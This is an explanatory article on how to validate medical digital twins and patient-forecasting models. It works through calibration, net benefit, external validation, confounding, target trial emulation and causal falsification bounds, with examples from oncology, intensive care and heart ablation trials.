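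A common growth law is the Gompertz curve, in which growth slows as the tumour approaches a maximum size. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) uses it to constrain a learned forecast of lesion size. In its data, only 205 of the 2,117 lesions that could be followed between scans had five or more CT visits. About 44% of these were in the chest, 34% in the abdomen and the rest elsewhere, so one growth law is unlikely to suit them all.

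### Forecasters trained on health records

Most recent data-driven forecasting models are designed like language models. Developers turn a patient's record into a sequence of tokens, each standing for something like a diagnosis, a test result or an interval of time, and the model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. Sampling one token after another produces a simulated future. To estimate the risk of an event, the program simulates many futures and counts how many contain it.

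Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, built Delphi-2M from the diagnoses of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The model uses past diagnoses, age, sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases comes next, and when. Its average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 at ten years. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores, but predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which it does not use.

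Forecasts can be checked sooner in intensive care. TWICE (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) learned from the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in one Massachusetts health system. A day after a patient's admission, it simulates 50 possible futures and estimates the risks of 19 outcomes, such as low blood pressure or death. Its mean AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional configurations, which, unlike TWICE, were trained on each outcome. TWICE was better at predicting events within a day, such as the start of ventilation, and worse at predicting death.

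The largest of these models is *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), from the health records company Epic. It has 4.3 billion parameters and draws on a database of more than 300 million patients. Its AUCs for predicting death ranged from 0.821 to 0.942 across hospice, hospital and outpatient settings.

*Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2025) presents DT-GPT, which predicts laboratory values and other scores instead of events. DT-GPT is an existing medical language model trained further on patient histories written as text. It had the lowest average error of 15 methods on lung cancer, intensive care and Alzheimer's data, but its error was only 3.4%, 1.3% and 1.8% lower than the runner-up's. On two of the three datasets, the runner-up was LightGBM, a standard method based on decision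 trees.

HealthArc, the model in *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the Bayesian scheme. It represents the patient's condition as a list of numbers that a learned equation updates between measurements. When a result arrives, the model compares it with the result it predicted and corrects its estimate of the condition according to the gap, making no correction if the two match. The size of the correction is learned rather than set by Bayes' rule, and it doesn't explicitly account for measurement error. HealthArc's error in forecasting vital signs and laboratory values over the first week was 6.7% lower than the best competing model's in one hospital database and 3.4% lower in another.

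These improvements are real but mostly small, and they were measured on stored records. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records on models that simulate how patients change and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most of the work they reviewed was retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

### Calibration

Suppose a twin gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk and 36 of them have the event. It predicted 20 events, so the ratio of observed to expected events is

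$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{36}{200 \times 0.10} = 1.8$$

A twin may rank patients perfectly and still underestimate their risk. If it divides everyone's true risk by 1.8, a urologist who orders biopsies at a predicted risk of 10% won't biopsy any man whose true risk is between 10% and 18%.

An overall ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The calibration slope helps to detect this. It is the value of $\beta$ that best fits

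$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and $P$ the actual one. Perfect calibration means $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they stay too close to the middle. Plotting observed against predicted risk as a flexible curve can reveal errors that a single slope misses.

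*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports a model that predicts which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. On patients from later phases of the same research programme, its AUC held up, but its calibration slope was 2.06. With $\alpha$ at 0, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to an actual risk of about 5%, and a predicted 80% to about 95%.

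Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks using outcomes from the new setting. Platt scaling does this by fitting the two numbers in the equation above, and afterwards the slope for the Alzheimer's model was statistically compatible with 1. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, overcorrected on the 205 available patients and left a slope of 0.14, which means the predictions were far too extreme. A hospital with few recorded outcomes is therefore probably better off with Platt scaling.

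In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer, the type of network behind language models, ranked patients better than two simpler methods, but after Platt scaling all three were about equally well calibrated. Poor calibration is therefore often easy to correct if the hospital has local outcome data, while poor ranking usually needs a better model or better data.

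Risks estimated from simulated futures can be poorly calibrated. TWICE's predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for the conventional model. TWICE's risks were not adjusted to match outcomes, whereas the conventional model was fitted to each outcome. Estimating a risk from only 50 simulated futures is also imprecise. If unlimited simulations would give a patient a 10% risk, 50 will often give 6% or 14%. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of patients would get a prediction of exactly zero.

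TWICE also ends each simulated future after a fixed number of tokens, and about 30% of its futures ended before it was clear whether the patient left hospital alive. The futures that finish tend to be those in which the patient dies or goes home soon, so leaving out the rest can bias the risk. In an otherwise similar model with a shorter context, the average predicted risk of death was 8% above the rate in the training data until Lyu and colleagues doubled the token limit. Still, raw counts can be well calibrated. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) found close agreement between the simulated and real frequencies of all eight kinds of event it compared over seven days.

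### Net benefit

Good ranking and calibration don't show whether using the twin leads to better decisions than a simple rule such as ordering a biopsy for everyone. Net benefit compares them on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ the number with the disease whom the twin flags, $FP$ the number without it whom the twin flags, and $p$ the risk at which the doctor would act. This threshold also sets how much a false positive weighs relative to a true positive. A urologist who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy has one ninth the weight of a cancer found.

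Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have high-grade cancer, and the twin flags 80 of them along with 300 men who don't have it. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.300 × 1/9, or 0.047. Ordering a biopsy for all 1,000 gives 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9, which is 0, and ordering none also gives 0. Using the twin therefore has the same net benefit as finding 47 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies, even though it misses 20.

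Patients and doctors differ on the threshold, so researchers usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot it as a decision curve. Even before recalibration, the Alzheimer's model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds above 5%. This is possible because net benefit uses each prediction only to determine whether the patient is above or below the threshold, so a predicted 80% that should have been 95% makes no difference to a doctor who acts at 10%.

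Nitschke and colleagues list calibration curves and decision curve analysis among the ways to validate their twin. The net benefit that decision curve analysis estimates from past records assumes that doctors would have acted on the twin's forecasts, but real doctors may not.

### Other hospitals, later years and small groups

A model's AUC often falls in external validation. The AUCs in this table come from Shmatko and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery.

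| Model | AUC at home | AUC elsewhere | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 0.69 | 0.67 | Danish registries |
| TWICE, 17 outcomes | 0.830 | 0.737 | Another Boston hospital |
| TWICE, 17 outcomes | 0.830 | 0.763 | Hospitals across the US |
| Shu and colleagues | 0.892 | 0.782 | External patients |
| Taha-Mehlitz and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.60 | External patients |
| Liver transplant model | 0.731 | 0.755 | Later patients |

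TWICE's score fell by 0.09 when it was applied at another hospital in the same city. Part of that drop may come from the data conversion, which left out imaging orders, procedures and other data. The conventional model's score fell just as much there, which suggests that differences between the databases would hurt most models. Across the wider set of US hospitals, TWICE's score fell less than the conventional model's.

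The transplant model's result comes from temporal validation, a test on patients from a later period. Such a test is easier to arrange than one at another hospital, and it shows whether a model has kept up with changes in practice, but not whether it would work elsewhere. Only 15 of the 45 studies in the sepsis review had a strict test on later patients, on patients from another centre or by independent researchers. Only nine reported an explicit calibration analysis.

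A model can also learn patterns that come from how its dataset was assembled. In the UK Biobank, some participants' hospital records are missing. Delphi-2M predicts rates of diseases found only in hospital records that are about ten times higher for people who already have some hospital record than for people who have none. Part of that difference reflects real illness, but part reflects the missing records. The Biobank's volunteers are also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. All of them had to be alive to join, which distorts the estimates of mortality at younger ages.

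An average can hide worse results for one group of patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues' model predicted sickle cell crises with an AUC of 0.915 in adults but between 0.820 and 0.847 in children. Checking calibration in each group takes many patients. Even with all 200 patients in the example above, the ratio of 1.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.3. If 20 of them are over 80 and four have the event when the twin predicted two, the ratio is 2.0, but four or more events would occur about 13% of the time even if the predicted 10% risk were right.

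Vallée recommends choosing the groups in advance for clinical reasons and reporting the uncertainty for each. When a group has little data, it may be impossible to tell whether the twin is calibrated for it. Statistical methods that use data from larger groups can make the estimate more stable, but partly by assuming that the small group is similar to the others, which is what needs to be checked.

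### Intervals and whole trajectories

A forecast of a blood value should come with a range. If a twin gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the later measurements should fall inside them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, checked this for forecasts of 14 measures of a patient's condition three days ahead. Their model's 80% intervals contained only 65.5% of the measured values before recalibration and 81.4% after.

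Intervals can have high coverage but be too wide to be useful, so a report should also give their width. And 80% coverage overall could mean 95% for stable patients and 50% for the unstable ones whom doctors most need to watch.

Conformal prediction is a popular way to set the width of a forecast's interval. Developers set aside some patients, measure how far the forecasts miss for them, and make the interval wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those misses. The method guarantees average coverage if new patients resemble the ones set aside, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for a particular patient or after a move to a different hospital. The CT study used 27 lesions to set its intervals and 38 to test them. With 38 independent tests, the measured coverage could easily fall anywhere from 80% to 100% when the true coverage is 90%.

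A twin that simulates a patient's whole course needs further checks, because each step can look reasonable while the course as a whole doesn't. Li and colleagues simulated the first 14 days for 670 intensive care patients, 16 times each. The average stay was similar, at 2.92 days in the simulations and 2.80 in reality, but 44.2% of the simulated patients started breathing support, against 29.7% of the real ones. Episodes of breathing support with a recorded end lasted 20.6 hours in the simulations and 38.7 in reality. The errors grew as the simulations went on.

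A simple model can also pass the easier test of predicting how many patients are in each state. On hourly counts, Li and colleagues' neural network had an average error of 1.58%, while a traditional model with a handful of states and fixed rules for moving between them had an error of 1.24%. Matching these counts is therefore weak evidence that a twin can follow an individual patient.

Lyu and colleagues tested forecasts for individual patients more directly. They listed the kinds of event in each patient's real next 24 hours and in a simulated version, then divided the number in both lists by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.526. It fell to 0.278 when they compared the real day with a simulation of a different patient, so the model was using the patient's own history. Two simulations of the same patient overlapped by 0.522, about as much as a simulation overlapped with the real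 day. This is what we would expect if the simulations were right, because the real day would then be like one more simulation.

An overlap of about half also shows how much remains unpredictable, and forecasts over longer periods are even less precise. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to simulate the lives of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60, and the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and under 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. Delphi-2M is therefore much better suited to estimating how many people will fall ill than to predicting what will happen to one person.

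A twin's forecast also depends on how it summarises its simulations. DT-GPT averages 30 simulated courses into one, and its AUC for predicting dangerously low haemoglobin was 0.506, about the same as guessing. Makarov and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since only 1.2% of values were that low, but averaging probably contributes too. If 27 simulations give 11 g/dL and three give 7, the average is 10.6, which would not alarm a doctor. Counting the simulations with low values would give a 10% risk of dangerously low haemoglobin.

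A forecast has to arrive early enough to be useful. For one patient whom Lyu and colleagues followed, the predicted risk of ventilation was at most 0.26 from hour 26 to hour 54, then jumped to 0.86 at hour 56, about two hours before ventilation began. Removing everything that staff had recorded in the last two hours lowered the predicted risk by 0.56. Some of those entries may have shown the patient getting worse, but others may have shown staff already preparing for ventilation, in which case the twin would be predicting a decision the doctors had just made.

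### What a mechanistic twin must also show

If a mechanistic twin forecasts something that has happened to many similar patients, the tests above apply to it too. But Vallée points out that it may be particularly valuable for cases with no comparable patients, such as an unusual anatomy, where calibration against past outcomes is impossible. Confidence in the forecast then has to come from the model's structure and parameters.

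One thing to establish is parameter identifiability, which means that the patient's data are enough to determine the parameters. In the Gompertz model the tumour volume $V$ grows according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = aV \ln\frac{K}{V}$$

where $K$ is the maximum volume and $a$ controls how quickly growth slows. Take a tumour of 1 ml and two possible sets of parameters, one with $K$ = 100 ml and $a$ = 0.05 per month, the other with $K$ = 1,000 ml and $a$ = 0.033.

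| Time from first scan | $K$ = 100 ml | $K$ = 1,000 ml |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 ml | 1.9 ml |
| 6 months | 3.3 ml | 3.5 ml |
| 24 months | 25 ml | 44 ml |

Ordinary measurement error could hide the difference at six months, so the scans fit both versions, but the two-year forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.75. A twin that shows only the best-fitting curve would conceal this. It should either give the whole range or narrow it with outside information, such as a prior from other patients. If it uses a prior, the forecast depends heavily on it.

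Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs and parameters, one at a time or together, and measures how much the forecast changes. With the first set of parameters, raising $K$ by 10% raises the six-month volume by about 2.5% and the two-year volume by about 7%, while raising $a$ by 10% raises them by about 11% and 17%. The analysis can also show which extra measurement would be most useful. If small differences in how a radiologist outlines the tumour affect the forecast a lot, better outlining may help more than better equations.

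Developers also need to state the context of use, which Loewe and colleagues quote as "the specific role and scope of the computational model" in answering a question. The Gompertz twin might be good enough for choosing the date of the next scan, but not for deciding whether a patient can safely go without scans for two years. According to Vallée's review of the brain tumour twin, Chaudhuri and colleagues specified the biology, fitted it to each patient's scans and represented the uncertainty. But they had not compared the predicted tumour growth with real outcomes in an independent group of patients, or tested whether the intervals had the right coverage.

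### Reporting and credibility standards

Two standards cover prediction models in general, and Vallée wants developers to apply them to any twin that forecasts. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. The items include the source of the data, how the researchers chose the sample size and handled missing values, the model's discrimination and calibration, what they did about fairness, and whether others can get the code. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper on a badly calibrated model can satisfy it as long as it reports the poor calibration.

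Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, from 2025, to judge a paper on a prediction model. It has separate questions about the model's development and its testing, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer would ask, for example, whether the test patients resemble those in the intended clinic and whether the test included information from after the time of prediction. The reviewer then uses the answers to judge the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the test.

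For mechanistic models, the main standard is ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices. Developers state the question the model will help answer and its context of use, then assess the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the verification, validation and uncertainty analysis must be. A twin that helps choose a scan date would need less evidence than one that is the only reason for cancelling a biopsy.

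The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions. The FDA asks companies to define the context of use, assess the model risk, set credibility goals in advance, and explain whether the evidence meets them. The evidence can include checks of the code, laboratory tests, comparisons with patients and arguments that the model is biologically plausible. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not purely data-driven ones.

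A hybrid twin, or a Heidelberg-style twin with a tumour simulation feeding a machine-learning model, therefore needs both sets of standards, but neither set fully covers the connection between the parts. *Hepatobiliary cancers digital twins* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes some reporting items for this connection, including how the developers align and weight different types of data and how the twin performs when one type is missing. These items are for twins of liver and bile duct cancers, and the field has not yet standardised or validated them.

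## Simulating treatments, and testing the results in patients

Once a biopsy has found cancer, John Smith's urologist wants to know how Smith would fare with and without surgery. The twin's answers are counterfactual predictions, which estimate what would happen to a patient under a treatment he may not receive. Smith will experience only one of the two outcomes, so nobody can check the twin's prediction of the other. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that these predictions are right, because calibration compares forecasts with what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose.

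### A calibrated forecast that gives bad advice

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients have the same infection, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a new drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones. The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups.

| | Got the drug | Died | Didn't get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
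| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Suppose the hospital's twin has data on who got the drug but not on how ill they were. It predicts a 25% risk of death for patients on the drug and 16% for the rest, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. A doctor who switches the drug from "no" to "yes" on the Heidelberg dashboard would see the risk rise from 16% to 25% and would probably withhold the drug. But 250 of the 1,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it, compared with 175 if everybody had.

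Severity is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The 25% comes from a group that is four fifths severe cases, and the 16% from a group that is four fifths mild ones. Write $A$ for the treatment, $S$ for severity, and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ for death. The twin's forecast for treatment $a$ is

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_s P(Y=1 \mid A=a, S=s)\,P(S=s \mid A=a)$$

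The doctor needs the risk if everybody received $a$, written with the potential outcome $Y(a)$:

$$P(Y(a)=1) = \sum_s P(Y=1 \mid A=a, S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

The two sums differ only in their last factor. The forecast uses the mix of severities among the patients who received the treatment, and the causal quantity uses the mix among all patients. When severity is recorded, the second sum can be calculated, and it gives 17.5% with the drug and 25% without.

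The second formula only works if the records contain the confounders, and if some patients at each level of severity received each option. If no mild case had received the drug, the 5% would be a guess. Training a larger network on a million such patients wouldn't make up for missing confounders. It would only estimate the misleading 25% and 16% more precisely. And once doctors act on those figures, their choices enter the records that later models learn from.

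Mechanistic twins are partly protected from confounding because their equations represent causes directly. A tumour model, for example, may have a term for the cells that radiation kills. But the model also needs an estimate of how sensitive this patient's tumour is to radiation, and that estimate can be confounded if it comes from the records of patients whom doctors chose to irradiate.

### Writing the protocol of a trial nobody ran

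Before estimating the effect of a treatment, researchers have to say exactly which effect they mean, which is called the estimand. "Does surgery help?" is too vague. Something close to an estimand would be the difference in the ten-year risk of the cancer spreading between surgery within six months and regular monitoring, among men with newly diagnosed cancer confined to the prostate.

Vallée recommends that developers of counterfactual twins use target trial emulation, in which they write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. For John Smith's twin, the protocol might look like this.

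| Choice | In John Smith's case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Men with newly diagnosed cancer confined to the prostate who are fit for an operation | Comparing surgical patients with men too frail to have had surgery |
| Treatment strategies | Surgery within six months, or regular PSA tests and biopsies with surgery if the grade rises | Counting men who dropped out of care as "monitored" |
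| Assignment | Treated as random among men of the same age, grade, PSA and general health | Crediting surgery with the good health of the men surgeons select |
| Time zero | The date of diagnosis, for both strategies | Giving one group a head start |
| Follow-up | Until the cancer spreads, the man dies, or ten years pass | Comparing five years of one group with ten of the other |

Analysts often make mistakes in setting time zero, the start of follow-up. Suppose doctors start a useless drug three months after diagnosis, by which time 100 of 1,000 patients have died. Half of the remaining 900 take the drug, and 10% of each half die over the next nine months. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug finds 45 deaths among the 450 takers (10%) and 145 among the other 550 (26%). The drug seems to prevent most deaths because only patients who survived the first three months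 could take it, so all 100 early deaths are counted in the untreated group.

A common solution is to copy each patient's record and assign one copy to each strategy, with both copies starting at diagnosis. A copy leaves the analysis when the patient's real treatment departs from the assigned strategy, and the analyst gives more weight to similar patients who remain. Early deaths then count equally against both strategies.

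The protocol also has to specify how to handle patients who don't stick to their treatment. The estimand could be the effect of choosing surgery, whether or not the man goes through with it, or the effect of having it as planned. Death from other causes needs a rule too, since a man who dies of a heart attack in year three can no longer develop metastases. For treatments that change over time, Vallée wants developers to explain how they handled confounders that also change. A rising PSA can prompt hormone treatment, which then lowers the PSA, so simply holding PSA constant in the analysis would remove part of the treatment's effect.

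All of this fixes mistakes in design, but none of it supplies a confounder that nobody recorded. A surgeon may have judged that a man looked frail and never typed it in. Researchers can at least calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be. One common measure, the E-value, is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

where $RR$ is the ratio of the two risks. In the infection example the ratio is 25/16, or 1.56, which gives an E-value of 2.5. An unrecorded factor could therefore create the drug's apparent harm if it were 2.5 times as common among treated patients and made death 2.5 times as likely. Severity easily exceeds both figures, since severe illness was four times as common among the treated. Another check is to look at an outcome the treatment can't affect. If men who had prostate surgery also die less often in road accidents, the two groups probably differed from the start.

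### How records can refute a twin but not confirm it

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) examines what hospital records can prove about a twin if we make no assumption about confounding. It calls a twin "interventionally correct" if, for every starting condition and every sequence of treatments, the twin's simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes real patients would have. Because the definition compares distributions, one patient who does worse than the simulation predicted doesn't make the twin wrong.

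They then show that no one can certify a twin as correct in this sense from records alone. The outcome is missing for every treatment a patient didn't receive, and the patients who did receive it may differ in ways nobody recorded. Comparing simulations directly with records can even make a good twin look wrong. In the infection example, a correct twin without data on how ill each patient was would predict 17.5% deaths with the drug, but 25% of the patients who received it in the records died. Adjusting the twin to match the records would therefore make it incorrect.

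Records still limit what can be true. Half of the 1,000 patients received the drug, and 125 of them died. Nobody knows what the drug would have done to the other 500, but between 0 and 500 of them would have died. So if everyone had received it, there would have been between 125 and 625 deaths. More generally, if a fraction $\pi$ of patients received a treatment and a fraction $q$ of those patients died, then

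$$\pi q \;\le\; P(Y(a)=1) \;\le\; \pi q + (1-\pi)$$

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990. The range here is 12.5% to 62.5%, so a twin that predicts 10% deaths under the drug is wrong, whatever the confounders were. Twins that predict 17.5% and 40% both pass, although the true figure is 17.5%.

The same calculation for no drug gives 8% to 58%. The drug could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 45.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 54.5. A range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Without further assumptions, the records can rule out a twin's prediction for one treatment, but they can't show that one treatment is better than another.

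The range for a single treatment is narrower when a larger share of patients received it. If 95% of patients had the drug, the range would be only 5 points wide. The test is therefore stronger for usual care than for unusual treatments, which are often the ones a doctor would want to explore with a twin. The problem is worse for sequences of treatments, because fewer patients follow each one. If doctors choose between two doses about equally often at each of five times, only 3% of patients follow any given sequence, and the simple range for that sequence is 97 points wide. For sequences, Cornish and colleagues derive new bounds that can be considerably more informative than Manski's.

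They turned these bounds into a statistical test. It rejects a twin's prediction only when the prediction falls outside the bounds by more than chance could explain, and it can be run without knowing how the twin works inside. The test assumes that the recorded patients are independent draws from one population.

They applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using 11,677 records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers had previously checked Pulse against values from the medical literature and expert opinion. Each rejection gives developers a specific fault to look for, such as Pulse overestimating a blood value in a certain group of patients after a certain treatment. If a prediction isn't rejected, it may be right, or the range may have been too wide to reveal an error.

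If patients are randomised to get the drug or not, the 500 who receive it are a fair sample of all 1,000, so their outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened if everyone had received it. This replaces the range with a single estimate, subject to ordinary sampling error, and researchers can test a twin's prediction against it. The test covers only the treatments in the trial and the kinds of patients who joined it.

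### A radiotherapy twin tested on simulated patients

High-grade gliomas, brain tumours such as Sarah Jane's glioblastoma, usually get radiotherapy on a fixed schedule. In *Predictive digital twin for optimizing patient-specific radiotherapy regimens under uncertainty*, Chaudhuri, Pash and colleagues (2023) asked whether a twin could find a better schedule for each patient. Their brain tumour twin uses equations for how the tumour grows and responds to treatment, with parameters adjusted to each patient's MRI scans. It searches for schedules that balance tumour control against radiation dose, allowing for uncertainty in the parameters.

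Vallée audited this study as a worked example. In 100 simulated patients, the personalised schedules either delayed the tumour's progression by a median of about six days at the same total dose as standard radiotherapy, or reduced the total dose by 16.7% with comparable tumour control. If the standard dose is 60 gray, as it usually is for glioblastoma, the reduction would be 10 gray.

Even if the model is right, six days is a small gain. Doctors usually scan these patients every two or three months, so nobody would notice a six-day delay in one patient. A trial couldn't realistically detect it either. If half of the patients on standard treatment progress within seven months, a conventional trial would need to observe roughly 40,000 progressions to have an 80% chance of detecting the delay. The lower dose is more interesting, because radiation damages healthy brain tissue and a trial could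 test whether 50 gray controls the tumour about as well as 60.

Simulated patients can't settle that question, because their tumours behave as the model's equations specify. If real tumours contain cells that resist radiation and the equations leave them out, the simulation will show good control at the lower dose, however many patients are simulated. A simulated cohort is useful for checking that the search for better schedules works, and for rejecting schedules that fail even if the model is right.

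The paper calls the twin "predictive", but Vallée classifies its claim as counterfactual or interventional, because it compares and recommends treatments. Besides the missing comparison with real tumours, the audit lists several things that the team would need before clinical use:

- a statement of whether the twin supports planning, recommends a schedule or chooses one on its own
- an explicit estimand, with assumptions about who gets which treatment, whether they complete it, side effects and death from other causes
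- results by molecular subtype, tumour location and treatment centre
- evidence that the schedule doesn't change much with a different scanner, scan timing or outline of the tumour
- a prospective study of whether patients do better

This is a demanding list for a first methods paper tested only in simulation, and no hospital was proposing to use the twin on that evidence. The missing estimand matters most, because without it even a perfect match between predicted and observed tumour growth under standard radiotherapy would be no evidence of how tumours would grow under the personalised schedule, which no patient has received.

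### Heart twins that choose where to burn

Cardiologists have taken twins further into patient care than oncologists have. A heart attack can leave a scar in the wall of the heart's lower chambers, and an electrical wave can get trapped circling through it. The heart then beats too fast to pump properly, a condition called ventricular tachycardia. In ablation, a cardiologist threads a catheter into the heart and burns the tissue that completes the circuit. Finding that tissue usually takes hours of mapping while the patient is sedated.

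Natalia Trayanova's group at Johns Hopkins University builds a model of the patient's heart from a contrast MRI scan and simulates its electrical activity. The researchers stimulate the model until an arrhythmia appears, simulate burning the tissue responsible, and stimulate the model again to see whether another arrhythmia forms. The resulting targets go into the navigation system that guides the catheter. This is a direct use of counterfactual prediction, since each virtual burn is a treatment that the patient may or may not receive.

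Jonathan Chrispin and colleagues tried this on patients in the TWIN-VT study, reported in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026). The FDA limited the study to ten participants at one hospital, and there was no control group. At the end of the procedure, the doctors couldn't trigger the arrhythmia in any of the ten patients, and none had complications during or around the procedure.

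Accounts of the patients' outcomes after ablation differ. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports a 100% long-term success rate, compared with 60% for traditional ablation. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) reports that eight of ten patients were free of recurrence after a mean of about 13 months. ReachMD's *Digital Twin–Guided VT Ablation Shows Early Feasibility* (2026) describes no recurrent episodes over more than a year, apart from two brief early ones.

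These are the same ten patients counted in different ways. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used ‘Digital Twins’ of Patients’ Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats*, eight had no arrhythmia and took no drugs for it. The other two each had one episode within a month of the procedure, which their implanted defibrillators stopped, and have had none since. Chrispin gave the Associated Press (2026) the same count. The 100% figure leaves out these two early episodes because the patients' hearts were still healing.

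Leaving out early episodes is a reasonable convention, but it makes a big difference with ten patients. If the true success rate were 60%, as with conventional ablation, eight or more successes in ten would happen about 17% of the time, and ten out of ten would happen 0.6% of the time. Luck could therefore easily explain the result when early episodes are counted, but is a much less likely explanation when they are left out. The 60% also comes from other patients, whose doctors may have counted early episodes differently.

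The procedure took about half an hour instead of the usual three hours, according to Smithsonian magazine, citing *Science News*. That comparison excludes the time needed to build the model, which the team hopes to cut to minutes on a desktop computer.

In TWIN-VT, the cardiologists aimed only at the targets from the simulation and didn't look for their own, so their inability to trigger any arrhythmia afterwards suggests that those targets were good enough. The trial doesn't show that they were better than the targets a Johns Hopkins cardiologist would have found by hand, or that fewer burns would have failed. Babak Nazer, a cardiologist at the University of Washington who wasn't involved, said that larger studies would show whether the method is "a game-changer or a physiologically elegant widget".

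Researchers can also check the simulated circuits against catheter maps. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues did this prospectively in 18 patients who were having ablation anyway (*Personalized heart digital twins detect substrate abnormalities in scar-dependent ventricular tachycardia*). The most important comparison is with the scan alone, because a cardiologist can also pick targets by looking at the scar. In one such comparison, the simulations correctly located 13 of 16 sites with an electrical signal typical of the circuit's critical part, while the anatomy alone located 8. This supports simulating the heart's electrical activity, although 16 sites is a very small sample.

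The simulated circuit also depends on where the model puts the edge of the scar, which an MRI shows imperfectly. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* describes a method that builds several versions of the same heart with different plausible scars, then combines their circuits into a heat map of targets. When the method's developers compared simulated ECGs with real ones, they had to vary the scar to find the best match. A single model can therefore show no uncertainty about a target that a slightly different reading of the same scan would rule out.

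### A randomised trial of a heart model that may not be a twin

The InEurHeart trial is larger and has a control group. Researchers at 14 centres in France, Germany, Switzerland and Austria randomised 113 patients with ventricular tachycardia after a heart attack to conventional ablation or to ablation guided by a CT scan. In the CT group, software from the company inHEART turned the scan into a 3D model of the heart before the procedure. The trial's registry entry, *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*, lists procedure time as the primary endpoint, measured from the first catheter entering the chamber to the last burn. Recurrence was a secondary endpoint, and most of its measures counted only episodes more than 14 days after the procedure.

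IHU Liryc (2026), the Bordeaux heart institute from which inHEART emerged, gives these results:

| | CT-guided | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Mean procedure time | 120 minutes | 149 minutes |
| No recurrence at one year | 77% | 67% |
| Major complications | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The trial's main finding is a time saving of 19%. In a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out patients whose treatment departed from the plan, the saving is 28% (107.1 minutes versus 148.8, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Focus on EP*, 2025). The 19% figure is safer to quote, because leaving patients out can undo the randomisation. For example, if cardiologists abandoned the CT plan mostly in patients whose hearts were difficult to treat, the per-protocol analysis would drop the longest procedures from only one group. The cardiologists also knew which method they were using and decided when to stop,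 so their expectations could have influenced the procedure time.

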